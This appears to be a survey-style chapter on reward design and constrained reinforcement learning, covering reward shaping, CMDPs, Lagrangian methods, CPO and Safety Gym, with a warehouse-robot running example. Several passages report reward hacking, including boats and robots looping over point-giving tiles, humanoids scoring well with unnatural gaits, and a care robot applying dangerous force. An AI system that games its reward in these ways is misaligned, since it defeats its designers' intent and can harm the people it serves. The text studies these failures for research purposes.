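Designers can also make a reward more informative by adding hints, a practice called reward shaping. Suppose the warehouse designer has set the crash penalty at 100, so that the long route returns −8 and the short one −12. To help the robot find the long route, the designer gives it 5 points whenever it enters a marked square four steps along that route. The robot can then step off the square and back on repeatedly, losing 2 points and gaining 5 each time. If a run stops after 100 steps, the robot can enter the square 49 times and finish with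 145 points, compared with −3 for taking the long route to the loading bay.

In the gridworld experiments, two algorithms had to sail a boat clockwise round a track, earning 3 points each time they entered an arrow tile in the right direction. Both learned to collect points repeatedly by moving back and forth over a tile instead of completing the race. Leike and colleagues modelled the problem on a video game called CoastRunners, in which an agent had found a similar loophole.

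In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which hints are safe from this problem. The designer chooses a potential, Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the hint must be

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The policies that are optimal with these hints are then exactly the ones that were optimal without them. They also proved a converse: for any hint that doesn't have this form, there is some environment and some task reward for which every policy that is optimal with the hint is suboptimal without it.

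Without discounting, the first half of the theorem follows from addition. The hints along a route add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because the potentials in between cancel out. If all runs start in the same state and every final state has a potential of 0, the hints add the same total to every route, so the ranking doesn't change. In the warehouse, the designer could give the marked square a potential of 5 and every other square 0. The robot would then gain 5 points on entering the square and lose 5 on leaving it, so it would lose 2 points overall on each trip round the loop.

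The theorem implies that potential-based hints cannot fix an incorrect reward, though they can make a correct one more informative. If the designer had forgotten the crash penalty, the robot would still take the stairs, and good hints might only help it find them sooner. Intrinsic fear doesn't have the potential-based form, because it penalizes the agent for entering a dangerous state without an offsetting reward for leaving it. It can therefore change the best policy, which is why Lipton and colleagues needed their own guarantee.

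### How people design rewards

Designers often get these things wrong in published rewards for self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and judged that at least 13 used hints, including points for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. Yet changing lanes may be the safest way to pass someone who is behaving unpredictably. Of the 10 papers they studied most closely, 8 used hints, and none of those 8 described the hints separately from the underlying reward or discussed whether the hints preserved the best policy.

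For nine of the papers, Knox and colleagues could compare the return for a car that stays parked with the return for one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

They then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If a successful trip is worth 1 point, a crash −99 and staying parked 0, the break-even point is one crash in every 100 trips. Under all 9 rewards, driving scored better than staying parked even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would. The estimates are rough, and one of the rewards came from a racing game, but these problems could hardly explain so large a gap.

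Researchers choose such lenient penalties because a large penalty for every crash may teach a car that drives badly not to move, and then it never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The second approach starts with a reward that is informative and ends with one that is correct. It would suit a simulator better than a street, because the penalty for crashing is smallest when the car drives worst.

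Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, watched its behaviour and adjusted the numbers until they were satisfied. A reward tuned this way may work only with the learning algorithm, training time and situations they tested. Serena Booth, Knox and others examined the practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* cites that paper as evidence that the process is laborious and error-prone even for experts.

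Designers can compare a reward with people's judgements, as Knox and colleagues did with the parked car, whatever learning algorithm they use. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) develops a metric for how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's own. The metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

### Rewards written by language models

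Language models can now do much of the trial and error in designing a reward. A model writes several rewards as computer code from a description of the task. A program then trains an agent on each reward, tests the agents, and prompts the model to revise the best reward. In one run of a method called Eureka, a model wrote eight rewards for teaching a simulated robot to press a button, and the resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

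According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, rewards from such systems typically far outperform those that people write. The researchers compared six methods and tested 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. They also found that later rounds of revision helped less, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights in a sum and seldom changed its terms. Such revisions would do little about omission, since adjusting weights can't account for a danger that the sum leaves out.

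High scores didn't always mean good behaviour. Two of the researchers rated recordings of the trained agents. Of 67 policies for walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple scripts that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place. These scored about as well, so the loophole was in the benchmark's reward rather than a quirk of training.

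In another simulation, a robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. This one case is enough to show that a policy can score well and still be seriously dangerous. People watching a video can't easily see force, and raters' judgements of whether a task had succeeded matched the benchmark scores much less closely for these care tasks than for simple robot-arm tasks (a correlation of 0.36 against 0.78). The rating study was small, however, and both raters had co-written the paper.

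### Treating the reward as evidence

If designers can't avoid omissions, the agent could take the written reward less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward as evidence about what the designer wants. A designer usually has particular training situations in mind and checks that the reward produces good behaviour there. The agent therefore infers which true objectives would have led a sensible designer to write this reward for those situations. This gives it a range of plausible objectives, and it considers all of them to act cautiously in a new situation.

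Suppose the warehouse robot meets a puddle and can go around it in 3 extra steps. It starts with even odds that driving through a puddle is harmless or does 20 points' worth of damage. If the training warehouse had no puddles, the designer would have written the same reward whether or not puddles were harmful, so the odds don't change and a cautious robot takes the detour. But if the training warehouse had puddles and the robot drove straight through them under that reward, a designer who objected would probably have noticed and changed it. The lack of a penalty is then good evidence that puddles are harmless.

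An ordinary agent treats both cases alike and drives through the puddle. Inverse reward design can tell them apart without a separate safety signal, but it requires information about the conditions in which the designer wrote the reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses a similar kind of inference to make the designer's job easier, by having people write a separate reward for each training environment instead of one for all of them.

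The method requires the robot to distinguish a puddle from dry floor and to allow from the start for the possibility that the difference matters. A robot that treats everything new as a possible danger will also avoid fresh paint and harmless stickers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approach can help reduce side effects and reward hacking, and Leike and colleagues describe the results as promising, though on toy problems.

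### Costs can omit the same dangers

Designers who use a separate cost still have to foresee the dangers. Nangue Tasse and colleagues objected that someone has to write cost functions by hand too, and Knox and colleagues say that their checks apply equally to them. A cost that counts the learner's falls down the stairs doesn't cover puddles. It also stays at zero until the first fall, and a neural network that estimates future costs could forget about the stairs, just as one that estimates rewards could.

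A cost may work better than a reward for giving the agent hints. If the cost is never negative and the agent gains nothing by reducing it further once it is below the limit, the designer can assign a cost to being near the stairs without creating a loop in which the agent collects points. A cost that applies too broadly could still rule out good routes.

*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) addresses the problem that designers may not know the right cost or limit, because specifying them means anticipating every unsafe behaviour. Its system learns from whole runs, each labelled only as safe or unsafe, and works out how much each step contributed to the danger. In simulated control tasks, it performed nearly as well as a standard constrained method that knew the true costs. With this approach, people only have to recognise danger afterwards, which is easier than describing it in advance. But the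 labels in those experiments came from a script that applied the true safety rule, and a human labeller could miss the same dangers as a human designer.

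## Safety goals that one reward can and cannot express

A cost with a limit can describe a goal that no single reward can, even if the designer has listed every danger and the agent has finished learning. The warehouse robot's two original routes are enough to show this.

### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions, with the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state;
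- a probability distribution for the state in which a run starts;
- a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- one or more costs, c₁(s, a) to cₙ(s, a), with limits d₁ to dₙ;
- a discount factor γ.

For any policy π, let R(π) be the expected discounted sum of its rewards and Cᵢ(π) the expected discounted sum of its i-th cost. The problem is then to

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i.

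Without the costs, this is an ordinary Markov decision process, or MDP. "All policies" includes those that remember the whole run and those that choose at random. In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, neither ability helps, because a single policy that looks only at the current state and never randomises is best from every starting state. When the costs have limits, such a policy is no longer guaranteed to exist.

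### A 5% limit on crashes

Suppose the designer will accept crashes on at most 5% of runs. The short route takes 2 steps and has a 10% chance of a crash, while the long route takes 8 steps and never crashes. If the robot takes the short route on a share q of its runs and the long route on the rest, it crashes on 0.1q of its runs and needs 8 − 6q steps on average. A larger q means fewer steps, and the largest q within the limit is one half, so the best policy is to toss a coin at the start of each run to choose the route, which takes 5 steps on average.

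Now replace the limit with a crash penalty p. The expected return becomes

−8 + q × (6 − 0.1p).

This is a straight line in q, so the best choice is at one end or the other unless the line is flat.

| What the designer sets | Best share of short trips | Crash rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 60 | All | 10% | 2 |
| Penalty of exactly 60 | Any share (all tie) | 0 to 10% | 2 to 8 |
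| Penalty above 60 | None | 0 | 8 |
| Limit of 5% | Half | 5% | 5 |

No penalty makes the robot prefer the coin toss. With a penalty of exactly 60, the coin toss ties for best, but so does walking past the stairs every time.

### Why the two problems differ

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) uses an even smaller example to analyse the difference. An agent starts in a left state or a right state, and only its first step counts. It receives a reward to maximise and a second number, the negative of a cost, that must average at least 0. In the right state it can only stay, which gives 1 for both. In the left state it can stay, which gives 0 for both, or move right, which gives a reward of 1 and a second number of −1.

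Suppose 80% of runs start on the left. The other 20% contribute an average of 0.2 to the second number, which is enough to offset moving right on a quarter of the runs that start on the left, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The best policy therefore stays on the left with probability 0.75 and has an average reward of 0.4. The best policy that never randomises always stays and has an average reward of 0.2.

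If 90% of runs start on the left, the best probability of staying rises to 8/9. So, unlike in an ordinary MDP, the agent's best behavior on the left depends on how often other runs start on the right, even though those runs have no effect on this one.

A CMDP therefore cannot in general be recast as an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions. Under any single reward, if one of the two actions on the left has a higher value, the agent should always take it. If their values are equal, every mixture is equally good, so no reward makes 75% better than all other mixtures.

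A CMDP is not especially hard to solve when the designer knows how the environment works. Szepesvári describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The return and the costs are weighted sums of these frequencies, so finding the best policy becomes a linear program, a standard problem with fast solution methods. The best policy can choose each action from the current state alone, and with n limits it needs to randomise in at most n states.

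A common way to handle limits is to give each cost a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the weighted cost from the reward. The correct weight is 60 for the robot and 1 for the two-state example. With the correct weight, the best constrained policy maximises the merged reward, but so do many other policies, including some that exceed the limit. A learning algorithm given only the merged reward can therefore still learn a policy that exceeds the limit. Szepesvári calls the belief that the correct weight is enough the scalarization fallacy, where scalarization means merging several numbers into one.

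He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even on average against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, but only playing the three moves equally often leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, the agent needs a policy that would still work if someone changed the weight. Learning algorithms can look for one by adjusting the weight as they learn.

### What the reward hypothesis assumes

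Bowling and colleagues show which kinds of goals satisfy the reward hypothesis. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning records of everything that happens in a run, and between gambles over histories. One policy is better than another if the designer prefers the gamble it produces. They then prove that a reward function can represent the preferences exactly when five conditions hold:

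- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** A designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** A designer who prefers A to B still does so after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with a third gamble C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
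- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step. This factor serves as the discount.

The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They are enough to guarantee that a reward function exists, because the reward for each step can be whatever that step adds to the value of the history so far. But computing that reward may require remembering the entire run. The fifth condition ensures that the reward depends only on the latest step.

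A limit violates independence because mixing the same option into both sides of a choice can reverse the designer's preference. A designer with a 5% limit prefers any policy within it to any policy beyond it, and among policies within it prefers the one with fewer steps. This designer prefers the long route to the short one, which exceeds the limit. Mixing the long route half and half with itself leaves it unchanged at 8 steps. Mixing the short route half and half with the long one gives the coin toss, which takes 5 steps on average and stays within the limit, so the designer prefers the coin toss to the long route.

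The designer's ranking also violates continuity. The coin toss ranks first, the long route second and the short route third, so continuity requires some mixture of the coin toss and the short route to be exactly as good as the long route. No such mixture exists, because adding even a few more short trips to the coin toss breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than the long route.

Someone who believes the reward hypothesis could reply that the limit is the problem. When the coin sends the robot past the stairs, the robot has a 10% chance of crashing, and the designer would have rejected a policy of always taking that route. Under the limit, reducing crashes from 5% to 1% also counts for nothing, yet 5.1% is unacceptable. These are good reasons to doubt that a limit describes what anyone ultimately values, but they are less useful to a designer who has to meet a limit set by someone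 else.

The fifth condition can fail even for goals that involve no limit. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example by David Abel and colleagues in which a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in two states. In a warehouse version, a robot passes two blind corners and must keep to the same side at both, either left or right. If a reward makes both of these policies optimal, then left and right are both optimal at each corner, so switching sides between them is optimal too. The designer can avoid this by rewarding only one side or by including the robot's earlier choice in the state.

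### Ranking every policy

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) set a stricter standard. They count a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies, including the bad ones, in the order the designer wants. Requiring the reward only to make one chosen policy optimal would make the question trivial, because some Markovian reward does that for any policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises.

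They choose the stricter standard because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. With a crash penalty of 61, for example, the warehouse robot's long route is optimal and returns −8, but the short route returns −8.1. A learner that stops within 0.1 points of the optimum may therefore take the short route and crash on 10% of its runs.

By this standard, a single reward can combine several rewards only as a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate compare this with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility must, under certain conditions, be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The result rules out several natural ways to include safety:

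- putting safety strictly first and using the task reward only to break ties;
- judging a policy by whichever of its rewards is lowest;
- counting how many of several targets a policy meets;
- maximising one reward once another has reached a threshold, which is a cost with a limit.

There are exceptions where the rule makes no real difference, such as a limit that every policy already meets.

A single reward can't express the warehouse designer's 5% limit because the robot's expected return under any such reward changes linearly with the share of short trips. The return can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay level, but the designer wants a score that rises until half the trips are short and then drops. Skalse and Abate suggest a different intuition, that the best action may depend on what the agent has already collected. That doesn't explain the failure for limits on expected totals,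 since Szepesvári shows that randomising is enough for those limits and memory adds nothing.

Their third class of tasks, which they call modal, concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to the start, even if it never does. Suppose a warehouse has a storeroom whose door may lock behind the robot. The designer wants a penalty for going in if the door locks, but not otherwise. The state and the action are the same in either case, so a reward written in advance in terms of states and actions cannot be right for both.

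Skalse and Abate prove in general that, in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly for a modal task, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. They think the first result helps little in practice, because the designer would have to work out every state from which the robot can get back, and reinforcement learning is meant for environments the designer doesn't know.

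This objection is weaker if a program can map the building and compute the penalties, because the robot would still learn only from a reward. It also matters less for dangers that eventually cause harm. If going into the storeroom always leads to a crash later, a crash penalty will teach the robot to stay out. The difficult case is a robot that loses the ability to return but never needs it, because no crash occurs to trigger the penalty.

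Skalse and Abate argue that a robot trained in simulation only to avoid accidents may be less safe in a real building than one trained to avoid risky states, because the simulator may underestimate the chance that a risky state leads to an accident.

### Risk without a new signal

Like the worst-case methods in García and Fernández's survey, other risk-sensitive criteria make an agent more cautious about the reward it already receives. One such criterion, conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst 5% of runs.

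Suppose the crash penalty is 30. The short route, which uses the stairs, then returns −2 on nine runs in ten and −32 on the tenth. Its average of −5 beats the long route's −8. But the worst 5% of its runs are all crashes, which return −32, while the worst 5% on the long route average −8. An ordinary robot that maximizes average return therefore takes the short route, while a cautious one that maximizes the average of its worst 5% of runs takes the long route, even though both have the same reward function.

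The size of the penalty still matters. When crashes are rarer than 5%, this criterion gives each one 20 times its usual weight. If the short route led to a crash on 1% of runs, the penalty needed to rule out that route would fall from 600 to 30. At one crash in a million runs, it would fall from 6 million to 300,000. The criterion also cannot make up for a missing penalty, because weighting returns differently adds no information about danger. If the designer forgot the penalty, every run on the short route would return −2 whether or not the robot crashed, and the cautious robot would take the stairs like any other robot.

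A designer might hope to get the same caution by rewriting the reward for an ordinary agent. Economists often model caution with a utility that rises more slowly as the amount grows, such as a square root. For example, an agent might choose between a certain 5 points and a gamble that gives 11 points half the time and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher average, at 5.5 points. With square roots, the certain 5 points are worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average, so the agent prefers the certain points.

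Taking the square root of each step's reward wouldn't generally make the agent cautious about its total reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no other rewrite of the per-step reward would either. If two Markovian rewards rank every possible run in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the return under one is a positive constant times the return under the other, plus a constant. This rules out taking the square root of the return, along with the other standard formulas for risk aversion. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, and a reward for the current step can't reflect that.

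The theorem covers all conceivable runs, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached in only one way. Each state then identifies the full history that led to it, and the designer can adjust the reward at the end of each branch.

Bowling and colleagues give an example in which memory is essential. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If the designer dislikes variance enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it was given, so that the total is always 1. An agent that doesn't remember the first number can't do this. Once the state includes that number, a reward for a total of 1 produces the right behaviour.

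That repair recovers the best policy but not the designer's whole ranking. Suppose the designer scores a policy by its average total minus three times the variance. A certain total of 1 scores 1 and a certain total of 0 scores 0. Mixing each equally with a certain 0 reverses their order, because the first then scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and the second still scores 0. The variance criterion therefore violates independence, and a longer memory can't change that.

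### "Reward is enough" and the reply

*Reward is enough* is mainly about where intelligence comes from. Silver and his colleagues argue that abilities such as perception, language and social skill can all develop in an agent that maximises one reward in a rich enough environment. In a passage quoted in *Scalar reward is not enough*, they imagine an agent that gets 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, or set up a company.

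Peter Vamplew and his co-authors reply that this agent closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They agree that one reward may be enough for some abilities, such as learning and imitation. But they argue that it can't express many of the trade-offs intelligent agents have to make, and that relying on one reward would be dangerous even if it could express them all.

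Mathematical results on what a single reward can express mostly support the reply. A single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as Silver and his colleagues claimed, but Skalse and Abate show that it cannot represent any other kind of combination. Silver's claim about risk aversion is true if the state records enough of the past, but not for Markovian rewards in general.

The two sides also disagree about which problem is more general. Silver and his colleagues treated multiple objectives as a special case, but *Scalar reward is not enough* argues that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. That is formally correct, and Szepesvári likewise notes that every MDP is a CMDP without limits. Yet his practical advice is closer to Silver's. He thinks researchers should focus first on understanding the simpler problem of a single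 reward, because methods for it can be adapted to handle limits.

The argument about danger is less conclusive, because separate numbers help only with the dangers the designer has included. A second number for energy use, for example, would not stop the pebble collector from manipulating people. Vamplew and his co-authors describe two ways that separate numbers help with the included dangers.

One advantage of separate signals is that the designer can change priorities later. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can switch to a new trade-off almost at once, while one that has only seen the merged reward has to learn again. If the warehouse owner tightens the crash limit from 5% to 1%, a robot that knows the crash rate and length of each route can immediately cut its use of the short route from half of its trips to a tenth.

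The other is that the agent may recognise when it doesn't know which trade-off people would want. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The control system identifies it as an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. If there is time, it could ask a person or shut down safely. This also requires an estimate of the system's own uncertainty, which a list of rewards does not provide by itself.

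### Putting the past into the state

Several of these failures disappear when the state includes more of what has happened. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) applies this to cost limits by adding a run's total cost so far to the state. The method leaves the reward unchanged until that total exceeds the limit. It then subtracts the total multiplied by a penalty weight λ, and after that subtracts λ times each further cost.

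For example, an electric car must not run out of charge, so whether it can take a fast road that uses a lot of energy depends on how much it has already used. Once the state includes that amount, an ordinary agent can learn to take the fast road early in a trip and avoid it later.

Jiang and colleagues present their method as an equivalent, unconstrained form of the problem, but their theorems fully support that for only one of the four kinds of limit they consider.

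| Kind of limit | What the penalty achieves |
|---|---|
| On the total cost of every run | The best policy, with an infinite penalty |
| On the expected total cost | A policy within the limit if the penalty is large enough, but not necessarily the best one |
| On the probability of exceeding a total | The best policy for some probability, which depends on the penalty |
| On the expected excess over a total | The best policy for some excess, which depends on the penalty |

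The results for the last two rows use slightly different penalties from the one described above.

The 5% crash limit belongs in the second row. Adding the cost so far doesn't help, because it stays at 0 until the robot crashes, which ends the run. Their formula for a large enough penalty gives 6 ÷ 0.05 = 120. With that penalty, the robot always takes the long route, which is within the limit but takes 8 steps instead of 5.

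The same difficulty arises when the limit is a probability of crashing. A penalty below 60 gives the best policy for a 10% limit, and a penalty above 60 gives the best policy for a limit of zero. If a designer raises the penalty gradually, the learner's best policy will switch abruptly from one to the other without ever settling on a 5% chance of crashing.

The designer could instead restate the goal as a limit of 5 crashes in every 100 runs and treat the 100 runs as one long run. The state would then include the number of crashes so far. With a large enough penalty for a sixth crash, the best policy is to take the short route until the fifth crash and the long route after that. On average the robot takes the short route on about half of its runs, as with the coin toss, but it never has to randomise. A reward can therefore express a limit when the agent's own record shows whether it has kept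 to that limit. The drawbacks are that the robot has more states to learn about and takes all its risks early.

### Zero risk and robots that gamble

A single reward is enough for some safety goals. If the designer wants no crashes at all, any penalty above 60 makes the robot take the long way round, and the earlier results on finite penalties extend this to many deterministic problems. This works only where the agent can avoid crashes entirely. If every route carried some risk of a crash, no policy would satisfy a limit of zero, but a robot with a penalty would still choose a route. That is an advantage unless the designer would rather have the robot stay in its dock.

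More fundamentally, people may not want the policies that a reward can't express. Few warehouse owners would want a robot that decides at random whether to risk the stairs. Szepesvári himself says that randomising is hard to get people to accept in many applications, including autonomous driving, because it makes decisions difficult to explain and accountability unclear.

Even without random choices, a penalty isn't equivalent to a limit. Suppose the warehouse has a third route that takes 6 steps and leads to a crash on 5% of runs. This is the best route for a designer who accepts a crash rate of up to 5% and forbids coin tosses. To beat the short route, it needs a penalty above 80, because the robot takes 4 more steps to reduce the crash rate by 5 percentage points. To beat the long route, it needs a penalty below 40, so no penalty makes it the best of the three. *Scalar reward is not enough*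 describes the problem more generally, explaining that some of the best available trade-offs lie in a dip in the trade-off curve, where no set of weights selects them.

Forbidding random choices also makes the constrained problem harder to solve. The problem is a linear program if the policy can randomise, but otherwise even deciding whether any policy meets the limits is NP-hard, a result Szepesvári cites from a 2000 paper by Eugene Feinberg.

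The designer can still use a reward to get the robot onto the third route by deducting points for entering the other two. In this trivial sense, a reward can express any policy that doesn't randomise or rely on memory. But the designer would first have to know that the third route was the right one, which the robot was supposed to work out from the 5% limit.

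## Learning with a separate cost and a limit

A designer who sets a limit on crashes still needs an algorithm that finds a good policy within that limit. The most common algorithms adjust the crash penalty during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each crash. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training starts. With a limit, the designer chooses an acceptable crash rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car's crash rate is acceptable.

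### Adjusting the multiplier

The adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent follows its current policy for a batch of runs, and the program records rewards and costs separately.
2. The program uses these records to estimate the policy's expected return and its expected total cost.
3. It changes the policy to increase the return minus λ times the total cost.
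4. It raises λ if the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below.

The rule for the last step is

new λ = old λ + step size × (estimated cost − limit),

except that λ never drops below 0. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, use the same rule with an upper cap on λ, though they found that removing the cap made little difference.

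At any moment, the agent therefore learns from a single merged number, just as it would with a penalty in the reward. Unlike in a reward-only design, the program measures the cost separately and uses the limit to set the cost's weight. If the warehouse designer doubles the penalty for each step, the crash penalty needed also doubles, and the multiplier can rise to match it automatically.

For the warehouse robot with a 5% limit on crashes, the correct multiplier λ is 60. Suppose λ starts at 0 and the robot has already learned to take the short route on every trip. After each round, λ changes by 10 for each percentage point of difference between the crash rate and the limit. The share of short trips changes by 10 percentage points for each point of difference between the two routes' merged returns. The long route always returns −8.

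| Round | Share of short trips | Crash rate | λ | Merged return of short route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 100% | 10% | 50 | −7 |
| 3 | 100% | 10% | 100 | −12 |
| 4 | 60% | 6% | 150 | −17 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 160 | −18 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 110 | −13 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 60 | −8 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −3 |
| 9 | 50% | 5% | 0 | −2 |

In round 1, the crash rate is 5 percentage points over the limit, so λ rises to 50. The short route still has the higher merged return, so the robot keeps taking it, and λ rises to 100. In round 3, the short route's merged return is 4 points lower than the long route's, and the robot cuts its short trips to 60%. The crash rate is still over the limit in round 4, so λ keeps rising even though the short route's merged return is already 9 points lower.

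By round 5 the robot has stopped using the short route, but λ doesn't fall below 60 until round 8. The robot then returns to the stairs, and round 10 is identical to round 1. With these step sizes, the cycle repeats forever.

### Which should change more slowly

The robot's average crash rate over the nine rounds is about 4.6%, which is within the limit, but it exceeds the limit in four of the rounds. A designer who stopped training at the wrong moment would get a robot that crashes on 10% of its trips. The robot reaches the best policy in round 9, but nothing keeps it there, because even with the correct multiplier, all mixtures of the two routes score the same.

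In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári argues that the policy should change slowly and the multiplier quickly. He tested this on a problem with one state and two actions, where the best policy takes each action half the time. When the policy changed slowly, it settled on the right mixture after some oscillation. When he swapped the two speeds, the multiplier settled but the policy kept swinging between always taking one action and always taking the other. He says nearly all papers that use two speeds wrongly make the policy change faster than the multiplier.

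The warehouse shows why the order matters. If λ changes a tenth as fast as in the table, it stays between about 40 and 80. But the robot still has time to switch completely to whichever route is currently better, so its crash rate still swings between 0 and 10%. If instead the policy changes a tenth as fast, λ rises well above 60 soon after the robot exceeds the limit and falls well below 60 soon after the robot is back within the limit. The crash rate then swings between about 1% and 7%. To eliminate the swings, the designer also has to shrink both step sizes during training, as Szepesvári does.

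His evidence is limited. The test was tiny and had no noise, convergence was slow enough to worry him, and he had not seen a complete analysis of the method. Zhang and colleagues add that methods that update at several speeds need step sizes that meet strict requirements and can be hard to tune.

Another remedy, by Adam Stooke and colleagues, sets the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard device for holding a quantity such as a room's temperature steady. The ordinary rule adds up past excesses, so λ is still 160 after the robot has stopped crashing. A PID controller also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing. Zhang and colleagues report that this damps the swings in cost and reduces violations.

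### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, take a different approach. Their algorithm, CPO, tries to keep every policy within the limit during training, and not only the last one. It chooses each new policy by solving a small constrained problem: maximise the estimated gain in reward, subject to

- an estimated total cost no higher than the limit;
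- an average difference from the old policy no greater than a set amount, δ.

The second condition is necessary because the program estimates the new policy's cost using data from the old one. The estimate is accurate only if the two policies visit similar states. Researchers use the term "trust region" for the set of policies that are close enough to the old one.

Suppose the warehouse robot starts on the long route. With accurate estimates, CPO would let it take the short route a little more often after each update until its crash rate reached 5%, and then hold it there. CPO still uses a multiplier, but it calculates a new one for each update instead of adjusting the old one, so λ can't remain high after the crashes have stopped.

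Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost of the new policy is at most

limit + √(2δ) × γ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change the expected cost in any one state. This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

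Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first policy was within it and the estimates were exact. Its steps would be too small in practice when γ is close to 1, so they don't use it.

CPO also has to solve its small problem approximately, because a neural network has too many parameters for an exact solution. Zhang and colleagues identify three sources of error: estimating costs from a limited number of runs, replacing curved functions with simpler ones, and inverting a very large matrix indirectly. These errors can push the policy over the limit, and CPO then needs extra steps to recover. The first source affects any method that learns from samples. If the warehouse robot's true crash rate is 5%, the rate measured over 100 trips will often be anywhere from 3% to 7%.

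### The case for a standard method

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe exploration. They argued that designers should specify safety separately from the task, as safety engineers already do when they list hazards that a system must avoid.

They raised two objections to a fixed penalty. A designer can't convert a safety requirement into the right penalty before training the agent. Even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does nothing to keep the agent within the requirement while it learns. They also pointed out that safety requirements often have a point beyond which further reductions in cost don't make the system meaningfully safer, and a limit expresses that point directly.

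They acknowledged the criticism that a cost function can be wrong in the same ways as a reward function, so constraints only move the problem from one to the other. They replied that designers can learn costs from human data, as they do rewards, and that costs may be easier to reuse. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for teaching a robot to assemble another, but a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building. They presented this as a conjecture and did not test it.

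They also rely on the reward hypothesis as grounds for thinking that cost functions can express a vast range of limits on behaviour, because a cost function has the same form as a reward function.

### The Safety Gym results

Ray and colleagues built the Safety Gym environments to compare algorithms. Each environment uses one of three simulated robots: a simple one that moves on a flat surface, a car with two driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, or a four-legged walker called Doggo. The robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. Depending on the environment, it must avoid dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. There are 18 environments, one for each combination of robot, task and two levels of clutter, and the layout changes at the start of every run.

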